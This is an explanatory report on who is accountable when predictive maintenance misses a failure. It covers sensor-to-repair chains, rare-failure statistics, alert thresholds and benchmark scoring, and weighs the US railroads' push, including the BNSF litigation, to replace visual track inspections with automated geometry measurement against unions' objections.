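# Accountability when predictive maintenance is trusted and misses a failure

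## How maintenance forecasts work and how they miss a failure

Predictive maintenance uses data on the condition of equipment, rather than a fixed schedule, to decide when to inspect or repair it. Sensors on an aircraft engine, railway line or factory pump record quantities such as vibration, temperature and pressure, and software turns the readings into a forecast, which here means any output about future failure. In this report, the operator is the company that runs the equipment and must keep it safe, such as an airline, and the maker is the company that builds or supplies the monitoring system or the model inside it.

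Most of the time a monitoring system gives no warning, and maintenance staff take this to mean the equipment is healthy. The absence of a warning is therefore also a forecast, and it is sometimes wrong. A missed failure, or false negative, is a failure that the system did not warn of in time for anyone to prevent it. A false alarm is a warning about equipment that turns out to be sound. When an operator relies on the absence of a warning and the equipment fails, people disagree about whether the forecast should have replaced a human inspection and whether the operator or the maker should be held accountable for the miss. Both disputes depend on why the system gave no warning.

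### After failure, by schedule, by condition

The simplest way to maintain a machine is to repair it when it breaks, which works for a corridor lamp but not for a jet engine. Under scheduled maintenance, people inspect or replace parts at fixed intervals. Reliability engineers plot failure rates over a machine's life as a "bathtub curve". *Ensuring AI's trustworthiness*, a post on the OECD's AI site, illustrates the curve with a new car, which has many faults at first, then a long period of steady, random failures, then more failures as its parts age. Scheduled replacement helps in the last period, when parts wear out. It does little to prevent the random failures of the middle period, when a new part is as likely to fail tomorrow as an old one.

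In condition-based maintenance, a part is serviced when there is evidence that it is deteriorating. Careless (2025) writes in the trade magazine *Aviation Maintenance* that airlines began collecting structured health data more than five decades ago, but the data showed so little that repair companies kept to their schedules. The move to condition-based maintenance is still under way. Boeing lists tyre pressure, brake wear and fuel filter checks among the first tasks on its 787 approved for scheduling by condition. Oldfield, McMonies and Haig (2022), in *The future of condition based monitoring*, warn that adding AI to such monitoring may shift more of the decision-making from the people who run complex machinery to the machine.

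### One bearing, from sensor to repair

A sensor can measure tyre pressure directly, but a bearing's condition is harder to measure. Suppose a ball bearing's shaft turns 30 times a second, and metal fatigue has knocked a flake out of the fixed outer ring, leaving a pit called a spall. Every ball that rolls over the pit gives a small knock. With nine balls, each a fifth as wide as the circle their centres travel, the knocks come $\frac{9}{2} \times 30 \times (1 - 0.2) = 108$ times a second.

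A vibration sensor on the housing picks up those knocks along with everything else that shakes the machine. Software reduces the signal to a feature, a single number such as the strength of the vibration at 108 hertz. A recorder must take more than 216 samples a second to capture a vibration at that frequency, but full-flight recordings on airliners typically hold one sample a second, according to three Boeing engineers, Sindewald, Latini and Rice, in *Alert Lifecycle and Best Practices for Predictive Maintenance Alert Lifecycle Management* (2025). Nobody on the ground can recover the feature unless equipment on the aircraft computes it before the recorder reduces the number of samples.

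A model then turns the feature into a measure of risk. If that measure reaches the alarm threshold, the system sends an alert to the operator, whose staff accept it, reject it or let it expire. If they accept it, they raise a work order, and a mechanic opens the housing and replaces the bearing. All of this has to happen before the bearing fails. Sindewald and colleagues put the delay for sending and processing full-flight recordings at one to two days, so an alert that depends on those recordings will come too late if the fault causes a failure sooner than that.

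The model in the middle of this chain can take several different forms. The simplest is a fixed threshold, which triggers a warning when vibration passes a value that an engineer chose and anyone can look up.

An anomaly detector learns what healthy equipment looks like and scores departures from it. Europe's Rail (2025), the European Union's rail research partnership, describes a project in which the German long-distance train company DB Fernverkehr wants to use optical sensors to find defects in train shells and running gear. Ordinary image measurement can check dimensions against their nominal values, but dents, cracks and discolouration are harder to detect, so the paper suggests tools such as autoencoders. An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress an image and rebuild it. If it is trained only on images of sound parts, it rebuilds those well and images of cracked parts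 badly, so the rebuilding error can serve as the score, and training needs no examples of failure. Because the score measures how unusual a part looks rather than how dangerous a defect is, a harmless stain may exceed the threshold while a crack that looks like a scratch does not.

The most ambitious models estimate remaining useful life, the number of hours or flights left before failure. *Physics-based Remaining Useful Life Prediction for Aircraft Engine Bearing Prognosis* does this for a spall like the one above. Its model projects how the pit will grow under expected operating conditions until it reaches a failure limit. The result is a range of likely lifetimes, which the researchers compared with full-scale bearing tests. This kind of estimate can start only after a fault has been detected. Until then, *Modeling Propagation of Gas Path Damage* notes, statistics for the whole fleet are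 the best guide. Training data usually follow the same pattern. *SARNet* (2025), a bearing study, describes the common convention of holding remaining life constant until a "first prediction time" and then lowering it in a straight line to zero. If detection fails, a damaged bearing is therefore given the life expectancy of a healthy one.

### Few failures to learn from

Learned models need examples of failure, but companies normally repair equipment before it fails. *Neuro-symbolic AI for Predictive Maintenance (PdM)* (2026), a review, calls the resulting shortage of run-to-failure data the "single greatest threat" to the whole approach. Ramasso and Saxena observed in *Review and Analysis of Algorithmic Approaches Developed for Prognostics on CMAPSS Dataset* (2014) that field data often show a fault at some stage of growth but seldom follow it to failure, and owners often cannot share the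 data they have.

Because failures are rare, a bad model can also look accurate. Suppose 10 of 10,000 weekly bearing records come just before a failure. A model that always outputs "healthy" is right 99.9% of the time and misses every failure. Engineers therefore look at recall, the share of failures the model warned about, and precision, the share of warnings that were correct. But recall is hard to estimate from a few failures. A model that misses one failure in four on average still has about a 6% chance of catching ten out of ten. To show with 95% confidence that a model misses fewer than one in ten, an operator needs 29 failures and a warning before every one of them. Few operators of safety-critical equipment have that many.

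Researchers try to get around the shortage by using data from other equipment or generating artificial failures. *A Transferable Autologistic Model for Predicting Rare Failures in Heterogeneous Equipment* (2026) treats a separate model for each machine as often unrealistic, so it transfers what a model learned from other equipment. *Breaking the Homogeneity Assumption* (2026) argues that a single generator may fail to distinguish between types of failure, and trains generators for the separate types. That should help with recorded types, but it cannot supply a type that nobody has recorded.

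The field's best-known benchmark, NASA's C-MAPSS data, avoids the problem by simulating failures in a computer model of a turbofan engine. In *Damage Propagation Modeling for Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Simulation* (2008), Saxena, Goebel and colleagues made losses of flow and efficiency grow exponentially until a health index reached zero. The four main sets contain 709 training engines. Of the 40 studies that Ramasso and Saxena reviewed, 22 used the simplest set, which has one type of fault and one operating condition. A good result on C-MAPSS is evidence that a method can track smooth deterioration in noisy data, but only weak evidence that it can predict the failure of a part that gives little warning.

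### Where to set the threshold

Whatever the model, someone has to choose the point at which it warns. Let $p$ be the probability that the part fails before the next chance to look at it, $C$ the cost of a check and $L$ the cost of the failure. Skipping the check costs $pL$ on average. If a check would find the fault and a repair would prevent the failure, the check is worth making when

$$pL > C, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{C}{L}.$$

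If a check costs $2,000 and a failure costs $10 million, a check is worthwhile once the chance of failure reaches 2,000 / 10,000,000 = 0.0002, or one in 5,000. At that threshold, about 4,999 in 5,000 checks find nothing, but the checks still pay for themselves. If the system sends an alert only at 1%, a bearing with a 0.9% chance of failing triggers none, even though its expected loss is $90,000 and a check costs $2,000. Staff who take the lack of an alert to mean the bearing is healthy are mistaken, because it means only that the forecast chance of failure is below 1%.

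The rule is simple, but its inputs are hard to determine. If a check finds only 80% of faults, the threshold rises to 0.00025. Opening a sound machine can introduce a fault, which raises the cost of a check. The maker and the operator also bear different costs, so the best threshold for one may not be the best for the other. The hardest input to estimate is $p$, because telling a risk of one in 5,000 from one in 50,000 takes data on far more failures than most operators have seen. A model can also rank bearings correctly from worst to best while its probabilities are wrong by a factor of ten.

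Sindewald and colleagues want engineers to set cost-based minimum performance requirements before they build an alert. For alerts already in service, however, they propose judging performance mainly by whether operators accept the alerts or let them expire, and computing precision and recall only for the weakest. They reason that records of removed parts and logbook entries are hard to use at scale, and that Boeing's catalogue has thousands of alerts. But a missed failure triggers no alert for operators to accept or reject, so an alert that they accept every time could miss half the failures it targets and still rank among the best.

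### How research scores a late estimate

Remaining-life research does count errors in the dangerous direction more heavily. An estimate that is too long may end in a failure in flight, while one that is too short wastes part of a good component, as *Predictive Maintenance* (2026), a study of combat aircraft engines, puts the contrast. The NASA benchmark's score takes $d$, the estimated life minus the true life in flight cycles, and assigns each engine a penalty:

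$$s = \begin{cases} e^{-d/13} - 1 & \text{if } d < 0 \text{ (estimate too short)} \\ e^{d/10} - 1 & \text{if } d \ge 0 \text{ (estimate too long)} \end{cases}$$

The total score is the sum of the penalties for all engines, and lower is better. *FedCMAPSS* (2026) and *CruiseBench* (2026), two recent benchmarks, use the same constants, 13 and 10. If an engine has 50 cycles left, an estimate of 70 is 20 cycles late and gets a penalty of $e^{2} - 1 \approx 6.4$, while an estimate of 30 is 20 cycles early and gets a penalty of $e^{20/13} - 1 \approx 3.7$.

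So the late error counts for less than twice as much as the early one, although the costs in the bearing example differed by a factor of 5,000. The score is a convention for ranking methods and should not be treated as a safety case. The score from a 2012 bearing contest, which *SARNet* uses, penalizes late errors more heavily. It gives 1 for a perfect estimate, 0.5 for one that is 20% too short and about 0.06 for one that is 20% too long. *Factorized axis convolutional gated recurrent unit with dynamic adaptive pooling* (2026) applies the constants 13 and 10 to bearing lives rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Errors on that scale can hardly exceed 1, so the late penalty is at most about 1.3 times the early one.

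This asymmetry does not necessarily affect how a model is trained. *CruiseBench* trains on squared error, which treats late and early predictions alike, and applies the asymmetric score only afterwards. *Performance Benchmarking and Analysis of Prognostic Methods for CMAPSS Datasets* (Ramasso and Saxena, 2014) reports that the winning team in NASA's original 2008 contest capped its life estimates to reduce the risk of late penalties. The organisers had altered the final test data partly to catch that tactic. On those data, the sixth-placed entry had a smaller mean squared error than the fourth and fifth, so ranking by that measure would have changed the order.

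### Three kinds of miss

A miss can start at any point between the sensor and the mechanic, and the point matters for deciding who could have prevented it.

Sometimes the system cannot sense the fault. At Eastleigh in southern England, a train derailed after rail fastenings broke below the surface of the concrete that held them. Neither visual inspections nor measurements of the track's geometry revealed the breaks, according to the Rail Accident Investigation Branch, RAIB (2021). Lowering an alert threshold would not have helped. In other cases, the equipment is never measured. *Derailment at Hopetown Junction, Darlington, 31 January 2026*, from the British investigators, records that Network Rail's measurement trains did not run on the line, so nobody had measured the gauge under the load of a train. Aircraft can also lack the necessary measurements. Boeing had a working alert for a cooling-air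 valve on the 737 MAX that failed when its seal tore. The supplier then redesigned the valve, and Sindewald and colleagues expect that useful alerts for the new version will not be possible until the aircraft transmits the valve motor's current, which it does not yet do.

In other cases, the fault is detected but falls below the level that prompts action. Before the derailment at Porthkerry in Wales, an inspection found the defective rail on 30 July 2014. RAIB (2015) found that Network Rail's standards did not class that type of defect as urgent and allowed 52 weeks to replace the rail. The train derailed before the rail was replaced. This threshold was set in a written standard rather than in software, but it worked the same way.

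Sometimes the system does warn, but nobody acts in time. Strictly speaking, this is not a false negative, because the forecast was correct. Responsibility for the miss lies with the people and procedures that received the warning. The 2023 crash of a US Air Force Osprey tiltrotor off Japan, which killed all eight crew, may be such a case. Aerossurance's *Deadly Delay*, a secondary account of the official inquiry, covers both the gearbox failure and the crew's decisions in flight. A less dramatic example would be an alert that expires in an airline's maintenance queue.

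Most of the accidents that investigators have examined involve fixed thresholds in instruments or rulebooks, not machine learning. These include the helicopter gearbox accidents in which a health and usage monitoring system (HUMS) was recording vibration. A few web and news searches up to December 2026 found no official investigation that names a learned model's miss as a cause, though one may exist. Sensor blindness and unheeded warnings remain problems for learned models, almost unchanged, since no model can use a signal it never receives or make a mechanic open a housing. Learned models can also miss faults that fall below the threshold, and their output can be harder to dispute. An engineer can read a 52-week rule and object to it, but a learned risk score may have no physical meaning to argue with. Sindewald and colleagues also expect machine-learning alerts to drift over time, so a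 fault that would have triggered a warning in the first year may not do so in the third.

The lack of an official finding is weak evidence that learned models are safe. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) warns that fast deployment can lead people to assume a system works until it demonstrably fails, and asks manufacturers to show adequate safety before broad use. Where people still inspect the same equipment, they may find a fault the model missed before it causes an accident, which leaves no accident to investigate.

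## The case for letting forecasts replace some inspections

US freight railroads have argued this case for years, to their regulator and in court. Federal rules dating from 1971 require people to inspect track by eye at fixed intervals, twice a week on the faster main lines. Inspectors walk the line or drive along it in a hi-rail vehicle, a truck with extra flanged wheels. In April 2025 the Association of American Railroads (AAR), the industry's trade body, asked the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) to let its members cut these inspections to twice a month if they also measured the track with instruments at least once a month. The association's lawyer set out the reasons in *TGMS Waiver Petition* (Gordon, 2025).

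The railroads claim that some routine inspections find so little that instruments, together with inspectors sent where the instruments detect possible problems, would do more for safety. They did not ask to abolish visual inspection, and every other kind of inspection in the rules would have continued. Airlines and aircraft manufacturers make a similar claim about some scheduled checks. A regulator that accepts such a claim grants a maintenance credit, which is permission to let monitoring replace or postpone a scheduled inspection.

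### Faults that people cannot see

Automated track inspection mostly measures geometry: the distance between the rails (the gauge), the difference in their heights, and how straight and level each one runs. Sensors on a rail car take the measurements at train speed, and software raises an alarm when one falls outside the legal limits for that class of track. Because those limits are fixed numbers, the comparison needs no machine learning.

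Instruments measure track geometry better than people do. The Federal Railroad Administration told Congress in *Automatic Track Geometry Measurement System Technology Test Programs* (2021) that automated systems measure gauge to within 0.04 inches. An inspector on foot with good hand tools is more likely to come within an eighth of an inch, and one riding in a truck has to stop and measure to be sure of a small deviation. A geometry car can also record how track behaves under the weight of a train, as the Association of American Railroads points out in *Enhancing Rail Safety Through Automated Track Inspections* (2025). Nobody had measured the track at Hopetown Junction under load before the derailment there.

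BNSF, one of the largest US railroads, reported that its inspectors found 4,796 geometry defects in 39.2 million miles of inspection, while its geometry cars found 64,657 in 97% fewer miles, according to Stephens (2024), in *Federal court orders FRA to allow BNSF Railway to expand track inspection*. That is roughly 0.012 defects per 100 miles for inspectors and 5.5 for the cars, a ratio of about 450 to one. The per-mile ratio is so high because inspectors pass over the same track twice a week, so most of their miles cover ground that a colleague has just checked. The ratio of total defects found, about 13 to one, is a better guide to who finds the defects, and it still heavily favours the cars.

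All these figures cover only geometry defects, not the blocked drains, cracked joints and rotten ties that inspectors also look for. The railroads reply that many of those faults eventually distort the track. The AAR's Mike Rush said in The Hill's *Railroads will be allowed to reduce inspections and rely more on technology* that the geometry holds if the components are working properly. This argument is reasonable for faults that gradually shift the rails, but it fails for a case like Eastleigh, where the fastenings broke and the geometry measurements did not reveal it.

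Newer systems try to inspect components directly with cameras and machine learning. The Federal Railroad Administration wrote in a second report to Congress, *Automated Track Inspection Technologies* (2023), that nobody had yet proved these tools to be as accurate or reliable as the required visual inspections. So the evidence is strong for instruments that compare a measurement with a limit, but much weaker for machine-learning models that interpret photographs.

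### Looking more often

A fault usually becomes detectable some time before it becomes dangerous, and every check in that period is a chance to catch it. A poor detector that checks every day can therefore miss fewer faults than a good one that checks once a month. Suppose the period lasts 60 days. A person who checks once a month and spots the fault 80% of the time gets two chances, and misses both in $0.2^2 = 4\%$ of cases. A sensor that spots it only 10% of the time but checks every day gets 60 chances, and misses them all in $0.9^{60} \approx 0.2\%$ of cases.

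The calculation assumes that each check is independent of the last, which is often false for a sensor. If a fault produces no signal the sensor can detect, sixty readings are no more likely to reveal it than one. Similarly, a model with its threshold set too high will pass the same borderline reading every day.

The argument suits aircraft, whose sensors record on every flight, better than it suits the railroads' own petition. Under the proposed minimum, instruments would measure a stretch of track 12 times a year and inspectors would look at it 24 times, fewer checks in total than the 104 visual inspections it gets today. The railroads have a better argument that repeated measurements can show the gauge widening at one place before it exceeds the legal limit, so a crew can repair it early. Gordon argues that a purely visual regime deals with a defect only once the inspector can see it. Railroads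 can also fit the instruments to ordinary trains and measure far more often than monthly, though the petition would not have required them to.

### How reliable human inspectors are

Forecasts have to be compared with inspections as people actually do them, and controlled studies have found those unreliable. In *Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges* (2001), Moore, Phares and colleagues tested 49 working inspectors from 25 state agencies on the same set of bridges for the US Federal Highway Administration. In routine inspections, the inspectors rated the main parts of each bridge from 0 to 9, and together they gave each part an average of four or five different ratings. About 68% of the ratings could be expected to fall within one point of the average. When the inspectors looked closely at welds for cracks, only about 4% of the weld inspections correctly reported one.

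In a benchmark study for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), published by Spencer in 1996, Sandia National Laboratories had twelve airline inspectors work through ten tasks on a Boeing 737 whose condition the researchers had already documented. The inspectors' results varied widely, and those who did well on one task did not necessarily do well on others. In a later Sandia experiment (See, 2015), 82 inspectors examined precision-made parts for nuclear weapons and rejected 85% of the defective parts and 35% of the sound ones.

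None of these studies tested track inspectors, and the spread between 4% and 85% shows how much depends on the fault. A fine crack in a painted weld is among the hardest faults to see with the naked eye, whereas anyone can see a washed-out embankment. The studies do establish that a completed inspection is a weak guarantee. An inspector who reports no faults is also making a kind of forecast, which can be a false negative.

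Inspection also puts people in danger. The AAR says that slips and falls are the largest source of employee injury in federal data, and that hi-rail vehicles face hazards at road crossings. The Reason Foundation, an advocacy group that supported the petition, cites data from the AAR's research arm, MxV Rail, in its comment *Expanding automated track inspection can improve rail safety* (2025). In those data, inspectors' time on the track fell by about a quarter when railroads cut visual inspections to once a week. The data measure exposure to injury, not injuries. In its answer to the petition, the Federal Railroad Administration (2025) said it still needed data to confirm that fewer inspections would mean fewer injuries.

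### Paying for both

Railroads may already use as much automated inspection as they like, but they want to do less of the manual inspection that is still required. According to Vantuono's *‘Arbitrary and Capricious’*, BNSF told the FRA that adding automated inspection on top of the existing duty was not "the optimal approach" for safety, efficiency or capacity. Trains cannot use a line while an inspector drives along it, and inspectors checking sound track could instead be repairing defects that a geometry car has already found. Railroads say they want to move inspectors from finding defects to fixing them.

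Some evidence from the test programmes is consistent with the idea that automation gives inspectors more time for what the instruments cannot assess. According to MxV Rail data reported by the Reason Foundation, the number of defects unrelated to geometry that inspectors found on the test lines rose from 10,645 before the programmes to 14,831 in 2021, when the programmes were under way. The number of geometry defects they found fell from 422 to 238. The railroads attribute the 39% rise in non-geometry defects to inspectors spending more time on switches and other equipment that the instruments cannot assess. Norfolk Southern likewise said that its track improved in areas outside the automated system's reach because inspectors had more time for them. This explanation is plausible, but inspectors would also find more defects if those parts of the track were getting worse, and the totals alone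 are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

However, the Federal Railroad Administration's 2024 proposal to make geometry measurement compulsory, *Track Geometry Measurement System (TGMS) Inspections*, found that all the affected railroads were already performing every required visual inspection and measuring geometry at least as often as the new rule would require. The agency wanted them to act on each geometry defect within an hour of detection. It estimated that this would take 94 more maintenance workers across all those railroads and cost about $123 million over ten years. If that estimate is roughly right, the cost of visual inspections is not what stops railroads from acting on their data.

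The savings might still do more good elsewhere. But the AAR's petition only required a railroad to keep its rate of geometry defects under a limit, not to spend the savings on repairs. Stephens reports that the unions, after years of layoffs, expect job losses instead.

### What the test programmes measured

In September 2018 the FRA approved BNSF's test programme on 1,348 miles of track in Nebraska, South Dakota and Wyoming. Five more large railroads followed: Norfolk Southern, Canadian National, CSX, Union Pacific and Canadian Pacific. Each programme ran in phases. The railroad measured track geometry more often and inspected by eye less often, and had to meet safety targets before moving to the next phase. FRA inspectors inspected the track by eye at the start to set a baseline, and later checked reported defects in the field. By November 2021 no train had derailed because of track geometry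 on any of the test lines.

The FRA's 2023 report describes the programmes but gives no defect rates. The published rates come from the industry. Gordon's petition says the test lines had 3.08 geometry defects per 100 miles before the programmes and 0.24 over the life of the programmes, a fall of 92%. The Reason Foundation reports that reportable derailments caused by track on those main lines fell from 11 a year to three, none of them due to the kinds of defect the instruments are meant to detect.

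These are good results, but they support adding measurement better than they support cutting inspections. The test lines were in better condition than average to begin with, since the industry-wide rate was 5.91. More importantly, the programmes combined added instruments with fewer visual inspections, and some railroads barely reduced the inspections. CSX never tried to go below the required two visual inspections a week, and the FRA wrote in 2025 that several railroads had not. Where a railroad adds instruments and keeps its inspectors, a falling defect rate is evidence that finding and repairing geometry defects works, but it doesn't show what happens when the inspectors come less often.

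### BNSF goes to court

In January 2021 the FRA gave BNSF a five-year waiver to continue with fewer visual inspections on its test lines and extend the practice to its 4,635-mile route between Chicago and Los Angeles. The FRA refused to allow this across the whole network, but said BNSF could ask for more territory if the first stage succeeded. BNSF asked that June for another 4,717 miles, mostly the line from Chicago to Seattle.

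By then the agency had a new head, Amit Bose, and it became more cautious under him. In March 2022 it turned down a request from BNSF because an advisory committee of railroads, unions and other groups was still working on a joint recommendation. It refused a similar request from Norfolk Southern the same year, and the remaining test programmes ended that November.

BNSF sued the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) for refusing to widen the railroad's waiver. In *BNSF Railway Company v. Federal Railroad Administration*, Judge Smith (2023) wrote for the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals that the agency had barely given a reason, and the court sent the decision back for a better explanation. The FRA refused again in June 2023, saying that the committee should finish its work on track inspection, that BNSF had not shown a wider waiver would improve safety, and that the railroad's record under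 the existing waiver did not justify more. The committee's work ended in March 2024 without agreement.

In June 2024 the court ordered the FRA to expand the waiver. The central point of the second opinion by Smith (2024), also in *BNSF Railway Company v. Federal Railroad Administration*, is that the FRA held the railroad to a higher standard than the law does. The law allows a waiver that is "in the public interest and consistent with railroad safety", but the FRA had demanded an improvement in safety. The judges also found that the agency had ignored its own earlier conclusions, including its 2021 view that the remaining visual inspections would deal with defects the instruments missed. They read the 2021 letter as a promise to expand the waiver if BNSF met the conditions.

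Judge James Graves agreed that the refusal was unlawful but dissented from the order. He read the 2021 letter as permission to ask for more, with no guarantee of getting it. He also agreed with the FRA that it could not fully judge BNSF's performance because BNSF had not reduced its visual inspections as far as the waiver allowed. He added that the harm from fewer inspections might take years to appear. He would have sent the matter back to the safety experts again.

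The ruling is a limited victory for the railroads. The majority decided that the agency had reasoned badly and broken a commitment to one company, but it did not reassess the engineering evidence. On the evidence, the strongest objection to calling the programme proven is Graves's doubt about the unused part of the waiver, and the majority did not answer it.

The FRA's 2024 proposal would have required geometry measurement three times a year and kept all the visual inspections. In April 2025 the AAR petitioned for fewer visual inspections, with a railroad returning to the old schedule if a route exceeded four geometry defects per 100 miles for two months running. Gordon explains that the association chose four partly so that much of the network would qualify. The test lines would have met that limit before their programmes began. In December 2025 the FRA granted a narrower waiver, with weekly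 inspections and stricter limits.

### How monitoring earns credit in aviation

Manufacturers, airlines and regulators together draw up an airliner's first maintenance schedule, using a method called MSG-3. Working groups list what each important system does, how it can fail, what causes each failure and how the failure would affect the aircraft. They look for a task that would prevent the failure or catch it early. An inspection qualifies only if the fault gives a detectable sign and the time between the sign and the failure is long and consistent enough for an inspection to fall within it.

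In newer versions of the method, once the group has chosen a task, it also asks whether health monitoring could serve the same purpose. If monitoring can cover everything the task was meant to find, it becomes an alternative to the task. If it can cover only some of the causes, the group may approve a hybrid, in which people still check for the rest. The original task stays in the schedule, so an airline without the sensors or the data link can keep doing it. Regulators approve the resulting document, and each airline then needs its own authority's permission to use the alternative.

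The FAA's guidance on that last stage is a 2022 advisory circular on integrated aircraft health management, which covers the whole chain from the sensor to the mechanic. To replace a manual tyre pressure check with a sensor, for example, an airline has to know that the sensor reads accurately, that the reading reaches the ground in time, that a low value leads to a work order, and what staff will do if the data stop arriving. The obvious fallback is to go back to the gauge. The AAR's petition had a similar rule for routes where a railroad missed a monthly measurement.

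This procedure provides the strongest case for replacement because it requires someone to name the failure and show that the monitoring can detect it. Tyre pressure monitoring passes easily because the sensor measures what the mechanic would have measured. A learned model that infers a bearing's condition from indirect signals is much harder to validate this way because there are so few failures to check it against.

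A learned model can also be used to schedule inspections without replacing them. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses corrosion as an example in its concept paper on machine learning (2024). Airlines normally look for corrosion at fixed intervals, although an aircraft parked overnight beside a warm sea will corrode faster than one based in a desert. The model estimates each aircraft's risk from its history of use and exposure, and inspectors check the aircraft at higher risk sooner. A person still inspects the metal eventually, so a wrong estimate would delay the discovery of corrosion rather than prevent it, but the delay could be dangerous if the model badly underestimates the risk. The example is an illustration for applicants, not evidence that such a model has worked in service.

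Boeing markets its Airplane Health Management system as the only predictive maintenance product with approval to schedule maintenance by an aircraft's actual condition. Read broadly, the claim is hard to accept, because Pratt & Whitney Canada has long let operators of its PT6A turboprop engine use trend monitoring to time some internal inspections, and FAA guidance has for two decades described how a helicopter's health and usage monitoring system (HUMS) can qualify for maintenance credit. The claim may hold in a narrower sense, for alternatives written into an airliner's approved maintenance schedule. Boeing's page cites no approval document that would settle the question, and competitors can also use MSG-3, the process for developing those schedules. The page limits the approval to "select fleets". It advertises a 64% cut in average delay time and savings of $1.2 million a month, but gives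 no figure for failures the system missed.

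## The case for keeping inspections alongside forecasts

The unions that opposed the railroads' 2025 petition accept much of what the railroads claim about automated inspection. Tony Cardwell, president of the Brotherhood of Maintenance of Way Employes Division (BMWED), the union of US track workers, told a House subcommittee that automated inspection can find certain geometry defects better than the human eye (*Written Testimony of Tony Cardwell*, 2025). The union backed the FRA's 2024 proposal, which the railroads opposed, to require geometry measurement on top of the existing visual inspections.

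Other opponents took the same position. The Transportation Trades Department, AFL-CIO (2025), which speaks for 38 unions, wrote that instruments should "supplement" visual inspections, the word the Code of Federal Regulations also uses. Twelve Democratic senators objected in a letter to the FRA that the petition did not explain how looking up to 75% less often for faults the instruments cannot detect would reduce derailments (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2025). Larsen and Titus (2025), two senior Democrats on the House transportation committee, also asked for the petition to be refused.

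The opponents also objected that the petition would have given railroads up to 72 hours to respond to a geometry defect found by instruments. When an inspector finds a defect, the railroad must immediately repair it or take another step, such as slowing the trains. The Association of American Railroads replied that the rules for high-speed passenger track already allow two days. In its December 2025 waiver, the Federal Railroad Administration cut the limit to 24 hours and required immediate protection against the most serious defects. The 24 hours begin only after a qualified employee validates the data, which the agency asked railroads to do promptly without setting a deadline.

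### Where the 26% comes from

The opponents mainly argue that automated inspection can't detect most kinds of track defect. According to Cardwell, federal rules require inspectors to look for 23 kinds, six of which concern geometry. Six of 23 is 26%, the share that the union says automated inspection can detect. As examples of the other 17 kinds, the senators gave broken ties, missing spikes and obstructions that a train could hit.

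Opponents have not always counted the same way. SMART-TD (2025), a union of train crews, quotes Cardwell as saying that inspectors look for 27 kinds of defect and that automation can detect about 27% of them. The Rail Passengers Association (2025) explains that the 27 are the 23 kinds in the rules plus four others that inspectors look for. If the instruments can detect none of those four, their share is six in 27, or 22%. An earlier FreightWaves article, *Railroads, union clash over use of track inspection technology*, reports the union's count as 213 regulations, about a quarter of them on geometry. The number is probably a mistake for Part 213, which contains the federal track standards.

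These are all percentages of defect types, not of the defects on the track or the derailments they cause. The union, BMWED, blurs this distinction on its website when it writes that automated inspection can detect only 26% of "all track related defects".

The instruments' share is smaller when measured by the number of defects found. According to BMWED's summary of the records BNSF submitted when it joined the waiver, inspectors found 7,142 defects and instruments found 719, or 9% of the total if the two counts don't overlap. But only 156 of the inspectors' defects concerned geometry, so the instruments found more than four times as many geometry defects.

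The Association of American Railroads cites a test in which automated inspection found 200 times as many defects as visual inspection. The union BMWED responds in *AAR Told Congress to Follow the Data. We Did* (2026) with the first month of reports under the waiver, when inspectors found about 3,573 defects and instruments about 454. The railroads' ratio presumably covers only geometry defects, while the union's covers every kind, so both can be right. Neither ratio shows how many defects both methods missed.

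Counting defects also gives a loose spike the same weight as a washed-out embankment. For evidence on danger, the union cites federal data on track accidents from 2016 to 2021, which FreightWaves reported. The union counts 48 accidents whose causes only a visual inspection could have discovered and 14 whose causes geometry measurement could have detected, or 23% of the 62. This count is a better basis for the coverage argument than the 26%, but it assumes that an inspector would have found the other 48 causes.

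Inspectors sometimes overlook the kinds of component faults that the unions want people to look for. On 2 February 2026, a commuter train derailed outside Toronto's Union Station because the screws across nine consecutive ties were loose, missing or degraded, and the rail moved about 3.5 centimetres. A report from the transit agency, Metrolinx, found that overreliance on visual inspection may have contributed (Loriggio, 2026, *Overreliance on visual inspections may have contributed to GO train derailment*).

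### The railroads' answer on coverage

If the railroads are right that many component faults eventually distort the track, the instruments indirectly cover many of the 17 other kinds of fault. The Association of American Railroads says defects in ballast, ties and spikes "typically" show up in the track's geometry, but gives no figure for how often or how early. Cardwell argues that inspectors spot such problems before they become defects. The association accepts that people are better at checking vegetation, turnouts and frogs (the parts that carry wheels across another rail).

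The railroads also say that their instruments now cover more than geometry. *Statement for the Record of Ian Jefferies* (2026), given to a Senate subcommittee, describes THOR, a BNSF camera system that uses machine learning to find broken rails and bars. THOR found 1,900 defects on 160,000 miles of track in 2025. Another railroad, CPKC, passes a current through the rails on lines without signals and stops trains when a break interrupts it. These systems weaken the claim that only a person can find a broken rail.

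However, the FRA's waiver does not require them. A railroad may inspect less often if it measures track geometry every month, but it loses that permission on a group of lines if the instruments find more than two geometry defects per 100 miles there. A separate limit applies to the most serious geometry defects. Neither limit covers ties, spikes or drainage, so a line with rotting ties could stay within both as long as the rails stay in position.

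Which defects a learned system finds is also partly a matter of choice. A geometry car is limited by what it measures, while a camera system finds the kinds of defect its maker trained it to recognise. Murphy (2026) reports that Matthew Keller, BNSF's general director of rail, told a conference that the company could "very easily" train its system to find load-bearing defects, in which a piece of metal gets jammed between the rail and the plate that supports it. Keller said BNSF had decided against it for now because each one found would force trains to slow to 25 miles an hour. BNSF replied that these were Keller's personal views and that reliable detection would take significant further development. On either account, BNSF chooses which defects its system looks for, and it would bear the cost of slower trains if the system looked for more.

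### What one more inspection catches

Keeping inspections can make sense even if the instruments are more accurate, because an unreliable check still catches some of what the others miss. Suppose monitoring misses 5% of the faults it is able to sense. Suppose also that two inspections take place between the time a fault becomes visible and the time it becomes dangerous, and that each misses 40%. If the errors are independent, the share that escapes all three checks is

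$$0.05 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.008,$$

or 0.8%. With only one inspection it is $0.05 \times 0.4 = 0.02$, or 2%. To bring the share back to 0.8%, the monitoring would have to miss only 2% of faults instead of 5%.

Better monitoring cannot compensate for dropping an inspection when the fault is one it cannot sense, such as a missing spike that has not yet let the rail move. One inspection misses 40% of those faults, and two miss $0.4 \times 0.4 = 16\%$.

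A railroad has both sorts of fault, so the result depends on the mix. Let $u$ be the share of all faults that the monitoring cannot sense. Even if the monitoring became perfect at detecting the rest, a single inspection would let more faults through than the present arrangement does when

$$0.4u > 0.16u + 0.008(1-u),$$

which is true once $u$ exceeds about 3%. On these numbers, if more than about one fault in 30 is invisible to the instruments, no improvement in the instruments can justify dropping an inspection.

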